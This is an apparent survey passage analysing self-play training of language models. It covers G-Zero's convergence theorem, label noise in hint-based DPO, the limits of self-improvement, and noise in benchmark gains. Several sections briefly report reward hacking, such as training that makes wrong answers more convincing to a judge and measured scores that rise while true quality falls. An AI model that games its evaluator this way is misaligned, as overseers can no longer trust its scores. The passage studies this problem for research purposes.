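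The next step shows that the generator's shortfall in round $t$ is at most $r\Psi_t$, where $\Psi_t$ is the remaining uncertainty about the features in which the generator differs from the best policy. Under Assumption 5, $\Psi_t \le \sqrt{C_Q}\,\hat\Psi_t/\alpha_S$, where $\hat\Psi_t$ is the novelty of the round's own pairs. So if the new pairs add little to what earlier pairs covered, little uncertainty can remain about real questions.

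Finally, an *elliptical-potential* argument limits how often the pairs can be novel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\big(1+\hat\Psi_t^2\big) \le d\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{T}{\lambda d}\right)$$

With a single feature, $\lambda = 1$ and differences of length 1, $\hat\Psi_t^2$ is 1 in the first round, ½ in the second and ⅓ in the third. The sum on the left is exactly $\log(1+T)$, which is 4.6 after 100 rounds. The sum grows much more slowly than the number of rounds, so some round $t_0$ must have added very little that was new.

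### What the proof leaves out

The proof doesn't use the formula for Hint-δ. It treats the filter as an arbitrary rule for keeping or dropping pairs, and the proposer as an arbitrary source of questions and hints. It would also work for a filter that kept the half of the pool with the highest δ, or one that ignored δ, provided the remaining pairs met Assumptions 4 and 5. Huang and colleagues write that the filter keeps label noise small if the retained pairs are "calibrated", meaning that the hinted answer is truly better with high probability. The theorem assumes that the retained pairs are calibrated, which is the claim a skeptic would want proved.

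The proof also assumes standard DPO, whereas G-Zero's training loss divides each answer's score by its length. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) points out, for its own variant of DPO, that dividing by length changes the objective from an answer's total reward to its average reward per token. In that paper's experiments, dividing by length significantly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks.

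The difference may have mattered for G-Zero too. Huang and colleagues tried a third round with the Llama model, and the quality checks rejected all 1,994 candidate pairs because the generator's answers had fallen below the 100-character minimum. They attribute this partly to the proposer's idiosyncratic hints, which raised δ without giving useful guidance. They add that the length-normalized loss worsened the problem, since shortening the preferred answer automatically raises its score per token.

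G-Zero also differs from the theorem by replacing the reference model with the current generator at the start of each round. This resets the drift penalty to zero, whereas the theorem uses the same reference model throughout. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses DPO with a moving reference and proves that every round brings the policy closer to the best one. But that proof assumes access to the true preference probabilities, and G-Zero has only its fixed rule.

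Even where all six assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training helps. It guarantees only one good round among the first $T$, and round 1 in the proof is the untrained generator. Later rounds could be worse, so a collapse like the one in the Llama run would not contradict the theorem. The theorem also doesn't identify the good round. The proof suggests picking the round whose pairs were least novel, but calculating $\hat\Psi_t$ requires the features, which are unknown. In practice one would have to compare the rounds on a benchmark or ask people to rate the answers, and both rely on an outside judgement of quality.

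### How large the noise term is

Huang and colleagues don't estimate $\eta$. The calculation below is not in their paper, but it uses only their definitions.

Assumption 2 makes the true label random. If the hinted answer is better by a quality gap $g$, a rater still prefers the unhinted answer with probability

$$p = \sigma(-g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}}.$$

G-Zero always labels the hinted answer as better, so $p$ is also the share of its labels that count as wrong. This share is 27% when the gap is 1 and 45% when the gap is 0.2. A large share of labels can therefore be wrong in the theorem's sense even if every hinted answer is better than the unhinted one.

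Assumption 4 adds up the feature differences of the wrongly labelled pairs and measures the total on the scale of $\Sigma_t$:

$$\left\|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{wrong}} w\right\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}} \le \sqrt{\eta}$$

Suppose every pair has the same $w$, of length 1, because the hints keep teaching the same lesson. After $n$ rounds, the sum has a length of about $np$, and $\Sigma$ has grown to $\lambda+n$ in that direction. The left-hand side is then

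$$\frac{np}{\sqrt{\lambda+n}} \approx p\sqrt{n}.$$

For a gap of 1 and a small $\lambda$, this is about 0.54 after four rounds and 2.7 after 100. Collecting more pairs per round doesn't reduce it, because $p$ is a proportion.

This growth undoes the benefit of further rounds. The full bound multiplies $r$ by a factor that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{T}$, which would gradually remove the effect of a fixed amount of noise. But if $\sqrt\eta$ grows like $\sqrt T$, the two cancel, and the noise part of the bound does not approach zero. When $B$ and the gap are both 1, that part stays above 5 for any small $\lambda$. Even the untrained generator is at most 1 below the best policy, so the theorem guarantees nothing new in this example.

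Huang and colleagues describe Assumption 4 as allowing wrong pairs so long as they don't concentrate in a direction with little coverage. In the example, the wrong pairs concentrate in the direction with the most coverage, and the total still grows. More varied hints wouldn't solve the problem. If every hinted answer is better by the same gap $g$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives about the same lower bound, $p\sqrt n$, however the feature differences vary in other directions. The differences all share a component in the direction of higher quality, and the errors accumulate along it.

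Some evidence suggests that hints tend to repeat a direction. *PreSO* (2026) compared how a model's internal representations shift when it sees a hint and when it sees a full solution. A single direction accounted for 52.2% of the variation across both kinds of shift, and the shifts from hints lay in a narrow band along it. But those hints were correct steps from known solutions, so advice about letters might have a different effect.

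### Why a label that is always right can mislead

A label can count as wrong even when it favours the better answer, because DPO infers the size of a quality gap from how often raters disagree. If 55% of raters prefer the hinted answer, the gap is 0.2, and if 95% do, it is about 3. G-Zero records 100% in both cases, so slight and large improvements look the same in the training data.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one answer always wins, DPO fits the labels best with an infinite quality gap. The best policy for that gap never gives the losing answer, however strong the drift penalty. In the self-play theorem, only the cap $B$ on the weights prevents this.

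For example, a question might have two possible answers, which the untrained generator gives equally often. One is better by 0.2, and $B$ is 3. The policy with the highest $J$ would give the better answer 55% of the time. DPO trained on one-sided labels raises the estimated gap to the cap, where the generator gives that answer 95% of the time. By the theorem's measure, the untrained generator falls short of the best policy by 0.005 and the trained one by 0.42.

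All of that loss comes from the drift penalty, and someone who cared only about answer quality would prefer the trained generator. The harm is greater when two improvements conflict. A hint to sound warmer might make a resignation letter slightly better, while a hint to state the correct notice period might make it much better. Both receive the same label, so if there is room for only one, the data don't favor the notice period.

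Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that early stopping limits the overshoot in practice, but the theorem assumes that training runs to the exact minimum. A standard correction for noisy labels wouldn't help. Chowdhury and colleagues show that DPO can tolerate labels reversed at random if the rate of reversal, $p$, is known, though the error bound grows by a factor of $1/(1-2p)$, which is about 2.2 at a rate of 27% and 10 at 45%. Their correction assumes that reversals are equally likely whichever answer the rater preferred, but in G-Zero a label is wrong exactly when the rater prefers the unhinted answer.

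### Whether the low-δ filter makes this worse

Huang and colleagues give two accounts of the filter that are hard to reconcile. When describing the method, they say low-δ pairs are useful because the two answers are hard to tell apart, but when discussing the theorem, they say the filter makes the labels reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters disagree most about answers that are close in quality. Huang and colleagues concede that pairs with a δ near zero add some label noise but expect the amount to be small.

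*RLCD* (2023), an earlier method, faced the same trade-off. It has a model answer under two contrasting prompts, one designed to produce the better answer, and labels the answers by prompt. According to its analysis, the labels are right only half the time when the prompts make no difference to quality. Widening the difference makes the labels more accurate, but it also makes the pairs too easy for the model to learn much from them.

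If low δ means a small quality gap, then keeping the lower half of the pool increases the noise. A filter that reduced the typical gap from 1 to 0.2 would raise the share of wrong labels from 27% to 45%. The smaller differences between the answers would compensate only at first, because if each $w$ has length $c$ instead of 1, the noise term is $npc/\sqrt{\lambda+nc^2}$, which also approaches $p\sqrt n$ as the rounds continue.

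The filter also prevents some wrong labels by removing disruptive hints such as "answer in verse". If such a hint makes a letter worse by 2, the label is wrong 88% of the time. Suppose some of the unfiltered hints are this bad and the rest improve the answer by 1, while every hint that passes the filter improves it by 0.2. The filter then lowers the share of wrong labels only if more than about 30% of the unfiltered hints are bad. Yang and colleagues offer some support for this kind of caution. Their defence against attackers drops the pairs with the largest feature differences, because a reversed label does the most damage there.

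Which effect is larger depends on how closely δ tracks quality. For instance, the filter would keep a hint that corrects one wrong figure in a long explanation, and the label on that pair would nearly always be right.

### How to test Assumption 4

Huang and colleagues print two first-round pairs that show why the labels need checking. One request is for a memorable slogan for eco-friendly diapers. Without the hint, the generator lists ten slogans, including "Eco-Friendly, Eco-Friendly, and Still Gentle". With the hint, it gives one and explains the choice. Many people would prefer the second answer, but someone looking for ideas might prefer the first. The other request is for a concise pitch email to a busy reader. The hinted version has a stronger opening, but it is longer and cites a statistic that someone would have to check.

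Blind ratings of such pairs would estimate both the error rate and the quality gap, since a 73% preference for the hinted answer corresponds to a gap of 1 and a 55% preference to a gap of 0.2. With one rating for each of 400 pairs, the overall preference rate would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. *J-Zero* checks its own labelling rules in a similar way, with a language model as the rater, and found that one rule was mostly wrong in the early rounds.

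The sample should include pairs that the filter rejected. If people prefer the hinted answer more often among the rejected pairs than among the retained ones, the filter is adding noise.

An overall error rate isn't enough to estimate $\eta$, however, because Assumption 4 also depends on the directions of the errors. One could approximate the features with the model's last hidden layer, add up the feature differences for the pairs on which raters preferred the unhinted answer, and calculate the noise term directly. Repeating this every round would show whether the noise term grows like $\sqrt n$. The result would depend on the choice of features, so it would be worth trying more than one set.

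The same ratings could also reduce the noise. DPO could train the model on the share of people who preferred each answer, instead of treating every hinted answer as certainly better, so that the model learns which improvements matter most. But G-Zero would then depend on human judgement in every round, which it was designed to avoid.

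## Where new ability could come from

The theorem about G-Zero compares the trained generator with the best policy it could represent, but leaves open where the knowledge needed to reach that policy would come from. The requests, the hints and both answers come from copies of one model. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing a model's own outputs cannot add information about the world that the model lacked. Yet most of these systems improved for at least a few rounds.

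Researchers offer three explanations for how self-play could produce new ability. Training may make the model do reliably what it already does occasionally. The model may be better at judging answers than at writing them, so its judgement can guide its writing. Or documents, tools or games may bring in information from outside the training loop. A system can draw on all three, but each implies a different limit on improvement.

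### Making occasional successes reliable

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 30% of attempts and can pick out a correct answer from those it has written. If it writes eight answers, the chance that at least one is correct is $1-0.7^8$, or 94%. Fine-tuning the model on the answer it picks from each set of eight will make it usually answer correctly in one attempt rather than several, without giving it any new information.

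Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this *sharpening* in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. (This Huang is not the first author of R-Zero and G-Zero.) They point out that computing the probability of any given answer is easy, but finding a model's most probable complete answer can require an enormous search. A model can therefore contain "hidden knowledge" that rarely appears in its answers.

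Their theory uses the model's own log-probability as the reward. A sharpened model puts nearly all its probability on the answer that the starting model considered most likely, for nearly every prompt. With a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result of this training is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is ¼, training raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a correct answer starts at 30%, three wrong answers at 20% each and another at 10%. Training raises the correct answer to 71%. But if one wrong answer starts at 40% and three others at 10% each, the correct answer falls from 30% to 19%.

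Sharpening therefore helps only if the model is more confident in its better answers. Huang, Block and colleagues found that this is often true on reasoning tasks. Across seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat the usual method of choosing the most probable token at each step.

The cost depends on how often the starting model produces its most likely answer, $y^\star$. They measure this with a *coverage coefficient*:

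$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star\mid x)}\right]$$

If $y^\star$ has a probability of 1% for every prompt, $C$ is 100. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and computes their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $C$. Even if every token of the most likely 200-token resignation letter had a probability of 0.9, the whole letter would appear about once in 1.4 billion attempts. A looser version of the theory accepts answers that are nearly the most likely, which requires much less coverage. But for letters the target is doubtful, since the most likely letter may be bland.

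*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tested whether training a model on its own successes can give it new ability. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote short programs that transform text, and an exact interpreter kept only the ones that worked. With eight attempts per task, the trained model solved more tasks than the untrained one, but with 64 attempts it solved fewer in all four training runs.

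For example, suppose the untrained model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 3%, while the trained model solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. The trained model does much better on a single attempt. But over 64 attempts, the untrained model is almost certain to solve the first problem and has an 86% chance of solving the second.

The interpreter made no mistakes, so an unreliable judge can't explain this limit. The training may have been too short or too narrow. Strozzi cites an earlier project, ProRL, in which a model trained with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning on varied tasks solved some problems that the starting model never solved. A similar test could compare one letter from the trained model with the best of 64 from the untrained model.

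### Whether repeated rounds overcome a weak start

Huang, Block and colleagues analyse a single round of training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many rounds, each using the current model's log-probability as the reward. It proves that a single round can fail on many prompts when the starting model's coverage coefficient, $\kappa_0$, is large, which means that the model has little confidence in its own top answers.

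After $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each, let $y_T^\star$ be the final model's most likely answer. The share of prompts on which the final model gives this answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, no more than

$$\frac{F + S_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt n}, \qquad F = c^{-1/2}, \qquad S_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between its top two answers. The proof assumes that both are above zero and that the model can represent the ideal result of each update. $F$ stays the same however long training runs, while $S_T$ reflects the influence of the starting model. With 10,000 samples and $c = 0.01$, each extra round divides $S_T$ by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated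 rounds overcome a poor starting model, because the influence of $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because extra rounds can at most halve the bound, which Fu and colleagues don't discuss. By definition, $c$ covers every round, including the start, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$ and $S_T$ is never larger than $F$. If $c$ is 0.01, for example, $F$ is 10 and $S_T$ starts at 10 or less. A weak starting model still makes $c$ small, which weakens the guarantee however many rounds follow.

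The theorem also defines failure as the final model being unsure of its top answer to a prompt, however good or bad that answer is. A model that always wrote the same terrible letter would therefore count as a complete success. The guarantee is of little use for long texts, because even the most likely letter has such a low probability that the bound exceeds 1 for any realistic number of samples.

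### When judging is easier than answering

People can often recognize a tactful letter that they couldn't have written. If a language model can do the same, its judgement is worth something as a training signal. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much with the *generation–verification gap*:

$$\text{gap} = J(\text{answers reweighted by the judge}) - J(\text{all answers})$$

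Here $J$ is average true quality, without the drift penalty in G-Zero's theorem. In the simplest version, the judge just discards some answers. If 40% of a model's answers are correct, and 55% of those the judge accepts are correct, the gap is 15 points. Training on the accepted answers can raise accuracy by about 15 points if the model learns to imitate them well.

As the gap closes, the judge's verdicts stop providing a useful signal. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters answer grade-school mathematics problems, then trained the models on the answers they had accepted. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models took about as long as smaller ones. As in Strozzi's experiment, the models solved more problems when given a few attempts but fewer when given many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognize rare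 correct answers and so trained themselves not to give them.

The gap between the accuracy of accepted answers and that of all answers can also close without the answers improving. In Zhou's audit of a judge-based loop, about 21% of answers were correct before training. The judge's error rates imply that about 28% of the answers it accepted were correct, a gap of 7 points. After training, the figures were about 20% and 21%. The gap had almost disappeared because wrong answers had become more convincing to the judge.

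Some tasks have almost no gap. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of a set of factual questions correctly, and filtering by its own judgement changed this by less than 1 point. If a model doesn't know a fact, it usually can't recognize it either. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model had a gap of 17 points, but the smaller Qwen-2 models had almost none, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues didn't test open-ended writing, so the size of the gap for letters is unknown.

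### How the judge limits the generator

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn this idea into a model of the whole training run. Let $U_s$ be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, and $U_v$ its uncertainty about the answers it selects as the best of several. Lower values are better. Both fall at rates that depend on the gap between them:

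$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E$$

Here $E$ grows with the gap $U_s - U_v$, and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so the ordinary answers catch up with the selected ones. If $E$ is proportional to the gap, both curves flatten out exponentially at

$$U_\infty = \frac{\alpha\,U_v(0) - \beta\,U_s(0)}{\alpha-\beta}.$$

Suppose uncertainty starts at 10 for the ordinary answers and 8 for the selected answers, and $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$. Uncertainty then levels off at 6. If the selected answers start at 9 instead, it levels off at 8. A model that begins with better judgement can therefore improve further.

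Curves of this shape fitted ten passes of training well, but Sun and colleagues call the equations a phenomenological model, meaning they chose them to match observed behaviour instead of deriving them from how networks learn. The equations also track uncertainty rather than error. Accuracy rose as uncertainty fell in Sun and colleagues' mathematics experiments, but the voting runs that Shafayat and colleagues studied became more consistent as they collapsed.

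Outside help works by improving the selected answers. When Sun and colleagues replaced some of Llama-3.2-3B's selections with answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-V3, Llama's accuracy on harder mathematics problems averaged 52.5%, compared with 49.2% without help. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 88.7% to 87.9%, on easier problems, where DeepSeek-V3's answers were no better than Llama's own selections.

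*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more rigorous result, for linear regression, that links the limit directly to the judge's accuracy. A model repeatedly generates data, a judge discards points too far from its own estimate, and the model retrains on the rest. Early rounds can help because filtering removes noise. Over many rounds, however, the model converges to the judge's estimate, so the gains stall or reverse unless that estimate is correct. A stricter judge changes only how fast the model converges. If language models behave similarly, a model whose judge gives higher scores to slightly too formal letters will eventually write them that way.

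*Odds Law* (2026) proves that no combination of judges reading the same evidence can beat the best possible decision from that evidence. A single judge may fall well short of that decision, so adding more judges may still help. Song and colleagues increased the largest Qwen-2 model's gap from about 2.5 to 3.7 points by accepting only answers that passed three different kinds of check by the same model.

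### Information that computation makes usable

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that the data-processing inequality measures the wrong thing because it doesn't account for the computation needed to draw conclusions. Under the inequality, everything that follows from a model's existing knowledge counts as already available. In practice, a model can learn a lot from working out those consequences.

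For example, a proposer can easily multiply 89 by 97 and then pose the problem of finding two primes whose product is 8,633. The proposer already has the answer, while the generator has to search for it. This adds no new facts to the loop, but the generator can learn a factoring method it didn't have before.

Liu, Qi and colleagues define *learnable information* relative to a learner with a limited size and computing budget. Among the models $P$ that fit within the budget, one minimizes the total description length of the data $X$:

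$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the information the model can't predict. The size of the best model, $|P^\star|$, is the learnable information. Both terms are very small for a page of zeros, while a page of random digits has a large second term but nothing to learn. Useful training data lies between these extremes, and which data is useful changes as the learner improves.

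They conclude that self-play can last only while the learnable information in its data keeps growing, and they set three requirements. Improvements in the generator must carry over to the proposer and the judge, the model's size or computing budget must grow, and the system must look for outside information that suits its current level.

Their experiments support only part of this argument. In a loop like Absolute Zero's, the estimated learnable information fluctuated sharply between rounds instead of rising. This fits their explanation of why such loops stall, but they didn't show that a system meeting the three requirements keeps improving. They acknowledge that the measure is new and that some learnable structure may be useless for the task.

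The argument is weakest for open-ended tasks. Liu, Qi and colleagues note that asking for a poem about spring takes less computation than writing one, so the generator's task is harder than the proposer's, as it is in factoring. But the factoring proposer already has the correct answer, while the poetry proposer has no good poem and there is no comparable way to tell whether the generator has succeeded. Liu, Qi and colleagues concede that their method for passing improvements between the roles currently works only where answers are easy to verify.

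### What documents add

Documents can supply both new material and an answer key. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used 20,000 web documents for both purposes, with one model acting as proposer and generator. The proposer reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in the text, either multiple choice or with a short answer such as a number. The generator has to answer without seeing the document, and a program checks the result. The proposer's reward is highest when half the generator's attempts succeed.

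SPICE raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on 11 reasoning benchmarks from 35.8% to 44.9%, compared with 39.5% for R-Zero, 40.7% for Absolute Zero and 43.0% for training on questions from a fixed proposer with 32 billion parameters.

In a separate comparison, the model reached 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. More than half of the improvement over the starting model didn't depend on documents. Switching the proposer to Absolute Zero's reward had at least as large an effect as removing the documents, lowering the score from 44.9% to 40.7% even with documents. Removing the documents also took away the reliable answer key, so the comparison doesn't show whether new facts or better checking made the difference.

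The generator in SPICE never reads the documents. Its only training signal is whether each answer matched, so a fact has to appear in one of its attempts before training can reinforce it. The documents therefore help select among the generator's answers but don't directly teach it what they contain. SCOPE removes this restriction by letting the generator search for information.

Liu, Qi and colleagues object that a fixed collection of documents eventually has nothing new to teach a model, and they cite SPICE as an example. Elsewhere in the same paper, they cite SPICE as evidence that a model can keep drawing harder questions from unchanging documents. SPICE was still improving when its run ended at 640 steps, so the run was too short to show which claim is right.

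### What each view relies on

G-Zero depends mainly on making occasional successes reliable, since its generator can already write the hinted answers when it has the hint. The limit is the best answer the model can write with the best advice it can give itself. This limit can rise if the habits it learns make further advice useful, but the loop may not move toward the limit because δ doesn't distinguish good advice from bad.

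SCOPE draws on outside information, so it is limited by what the documents can establish and what the search tool can find. For tact or clarity, it is still limited by the frozen judge. SpyRL's hidden text gives the players different knowledge but adds nothing new to the loop, so its gains in style are limited by the voters' existing sense of good writing.

J-Zero improves the judge along with the generator to keep the generation–verification gap open. In Sun and colleagues' equations, the gap never closes if $\beta$ equals $\alpha$, so the predicted plateau disappears. J-Zero's plateau with a frozen judge fits this account. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) adds support from reasoning tasks. It trains a judge to imitate a better-informed version of itself, and feedback from this judge raised the generator's accuracy by a relative 30% beyond the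 point where ordinary reinforcement learning had levelled off.

In J-Zero, some of the judge's extra information comes from computation, because the model divides a task into parts and does more work on the answer. This stops helping when dividing a task no longer improves the answer. J-Zero's judge also started with a large collection of outside preferences, so its progress doesn't show how far a model could get by training a judge from scratch.

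A data gate keeps bad tasks out but doesn't supply new ability. In Pu and colleagues' Python experiments, the interpreter added outside computation by running each program, and the agreement reward made the model's most common answers more reliable. The proposer's supply of suitable new tasks limited improvement. A gate for essays would have no program to run for answers, so any improvement would have to come from the reward or from outside material.

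### Why removing the judge doesn't remove the ceiling

A system without a judge still needs a rule for deciding which answers to make more likely. R-Zero uses a vote, and G-Zero uses the presence of a hint. These rules miss some errors too. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) argues that a training loop removes the errors its check can detect and keeps the ones it can't. Its example is a model that checks another model's outputs, but the argument doesn't depend on the kind of check.

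Removing the external judge prevents reward hacking that exploits the judge's mistakes, but it also removes any information the judge had that the generator lacks. Suppose G-Zero's generator has learned a false inflation figure and includes it in its explanation both with and without the hint. Both responses in the preference pair then contain the error, so the pair doesn't train the generator to drop it. Repeating the process with new hints won't help unless one of them happens to correct the figure. A judge with access to the true figure could have caught the error.

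Better scores from round to round don't show that a loop has gone beyond its limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows, in a formal model, that every accepted update can raise the measured score while the true score falls.

Self-play may still be useful even if there is a ceiling on what it can teach. If a model could always write a resignation letter as good as the best of its 64 attempts, most users would notice a large improvement, even though the model had learned nothing new about resigning from a job.

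## Whether the measured gains are real

G-Zero trains without an external judge, but Huang and colleagues still used one to score its open-ended answers. If training makes answers more convincing without making them better, as in Zhou's audit, the final score still rises. Benchmarks with exact answers avoid this problem, but their scores can also rise because of noise, memorized questions or better formatting rather than new ability.

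### What AlpacaEval corrects for

AlpacaEval's judge compares each of a model's answers with one from a fixed baseline model, so a preference for long answers would let a model win more often just by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the benchmark fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from the request, the model and the difference in length. In simplified form,

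$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(a + b_x + c\,\Delta).$$

Here $a$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $b_x$ adjusts for request $x$, and $\Delta$ measures how much longer the model's answer is. After fitting the regression, the benchmark sets $\Delta$ to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all requests. If $a + b_x$ is 0.2 for some request and the extra length adds 0.6, setting $\Delta$ to zero lowers the predicted chance of winning from 69% to 55%.

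According to *RainbowPO*, this raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. But that figure comes from a leaderboard of many different models, so it is weaker evidence that the benchmark can compare two versions of one model when training may have taught the later one to appeal to judges.

The regression also needs both long and short answers from each model, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If self-play made every letter much longer than the baseline's, the regression would have to extrapolate to predict how the judge would treat letters of equal length. AlpacaEval randomizes the order of the answers, which averages out any preference for the first one. But the formula has no term for headings, a confident tone or plausible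 mistakes, so a bias toward any of these remains in the score.

AlpacaEval has 805 requests, so a win rate near 9% has a standard error of about 1 point. The half-point drop for G-Zero's Qwen model could therefore easily be due to chance. J-Zero's 22-point gain with its 4B model is far too large to be due to chance, but it could still partly reflect the judge's biases.

### How much an untrained model appears to improve

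In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B through the same evaluation as the trained versions to measure how much a model seems to change without training. Any difference between two evaluations of the frozen copy is noise, so a trained model's gain has to be larger than that to count as real.

Xu and colleagues first gave the model one attempt per problem, always taking the most probable token. Between two such evaluations on 200 competition problems, the frozen copy appeared to learn 6 problems and forget 9. Always taking the most probable token should give the same answer every time, but servers process requests in batches, which can slightly alter the calculations. In a separate test, sending the requests one at a time reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. For their main results, they therefore sampled 128 answers per problem and compared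 success rates.

Claims of new ability are even more sensitive to noise. A common rule counts a problem as newly solvable if the starting model failed all 128 attempts and the trained model succeeds at least once. By this rule, the frozen copy newly solved 7 of the 25 AIME problems it had previously missed. A model with a true success rate of 1% on a problem has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts, and then a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

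Requiring two successes eliminated all seven false gains, but others appeared in a wider comparison. Xu and colleagues had eleven evaluations of the untrained model, one from the start of each experiment, and compared them in 110 ordered pairs. Across these pairs, the untrained model still passed the stricter rule on 5.8% of the problems it had missed in the first evaluation.

Their final method pools the eleven evaluations of the frozen model, which gives 1,408 attempts per problem. It then tests whether each problem's success rate is significantly higher after training, correcting for the number of problems tested. When they held out each frozen evaluation in turn and treated it as the trained model, the method detected no improvements.

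They applied this test to three kinds of self-training, each run for three rounds of 256 problems. STaR fine-tunes the model on its own answers that match the answer key. A second method keeps the answers that agree with a majority vote, and a third uses the vote as a reward in reinforcement learning. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on correct answers from a stronger teacher, gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the results on 60 AIME problems, including 22 that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

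| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Problems improved, of 60 | Improved among the 22 rarely solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, fine-tuning (three runs) | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 19, 4, 4 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Answer key (STaR) | +1.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Majority vote, reinforcement learning | +1.6 | 12 | 1 |
| Stronger teacher (three runs) | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 36, 37, 33 | 10, 11, 8 |
| None (frozen copy) | – | 0 | 0 |

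Some of the improvement from self-training is therefore real, but almost all of it is on problems the model already solved occasionally. This supports the view that self-training mainly makes occasional successes reliable. On the ten problems the untrained model never solved, even the teacher's advantage was not statistically significant.

Average accuracy also hid large losses. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, STaR raised accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model stopped reliably solving 106 problems it had solved before. The majority-vote version lost 88, while the frozen copy typically lost about 8.

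The reinforcement learning version collapsed into endless repetition in all three runs. In one of them, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between the update that damaged the model and the one that completed its collapse, so someone watching only the training signal would have thought the run was going well.

A limit on answer length caused a different error by making the most effective method, training on the teacher's answers, look the most harmful. The trained model had copied the teacher's wordy style, so the share of answers cut off at the limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%.

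*Phantom Gains* covers one model, one subject and about 270 training steps. Its results show how large a gain has to be before it counts as evidence, but they don't rule out self-play reaching new problems, because none of the methods tested has a proposer.

### The best round and the last round

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5 models on programming problems using REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method than GRPO, with a program checking the answers. In one long run, the 7B model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

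Lin also ran three 50-step campaigns, each starting where the previous one ended. The success rate peaked at 100%, 96% and 100% but ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. A penalty for drifting from a reference model didn't help. With it, the campaigns ended at 7%, 10% and 8%.

Lin then restarted training from different checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from the long run. After 20 more steps, the model from step 50 reached 81%, while the one from step 150 was at zero. Lin concludes that choosing the right checkpoint makes a large difference. But the two models' average success rates over those 20 steps were 27% and 24%, so scores at single steps must be very noisy, and part of the gap between the peak and the end is probably luck.

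Suppose training does nothing, so true accuracy stays at 40%, and each round's test score has a standard deviation of 2 points. The score after the tenth round will average 40%, but the best of the ten scores will average about 43.1%. Reporting the best round would therefore produce a false gain of about 3 points. Testing the model from that round on new questions would give an average score of 40%.

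The stopping rule in J-Zero's comparison introduces some selection of this kind, but that selection probably matters little for J-Zero's own 4B model, which never stopped improving.

Some of the collapses are real even after allowing for luck. In chains of ten 20-step campaigns, the 7B model ended at an average of 11.8% over five runs. Stopping each campaign soon after its expected peak and carrying the best checkpoint forward raised this to 22.2% over three runs. GRPO reached 20.7% over five runs without early stopping, but the score fell about 17 points from the peak to the end of a typical campaign. Combining GRPO with early stopping gave only 17.0%, because one of three runs collapsed in the last campaign.

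### Random rewards and Qwen models

A gain that passes all these checks may still have little to do with the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 0 or 1 at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote by 27.1, and rewarding only certain wrong answers by 24.1. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing or got worse when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers.

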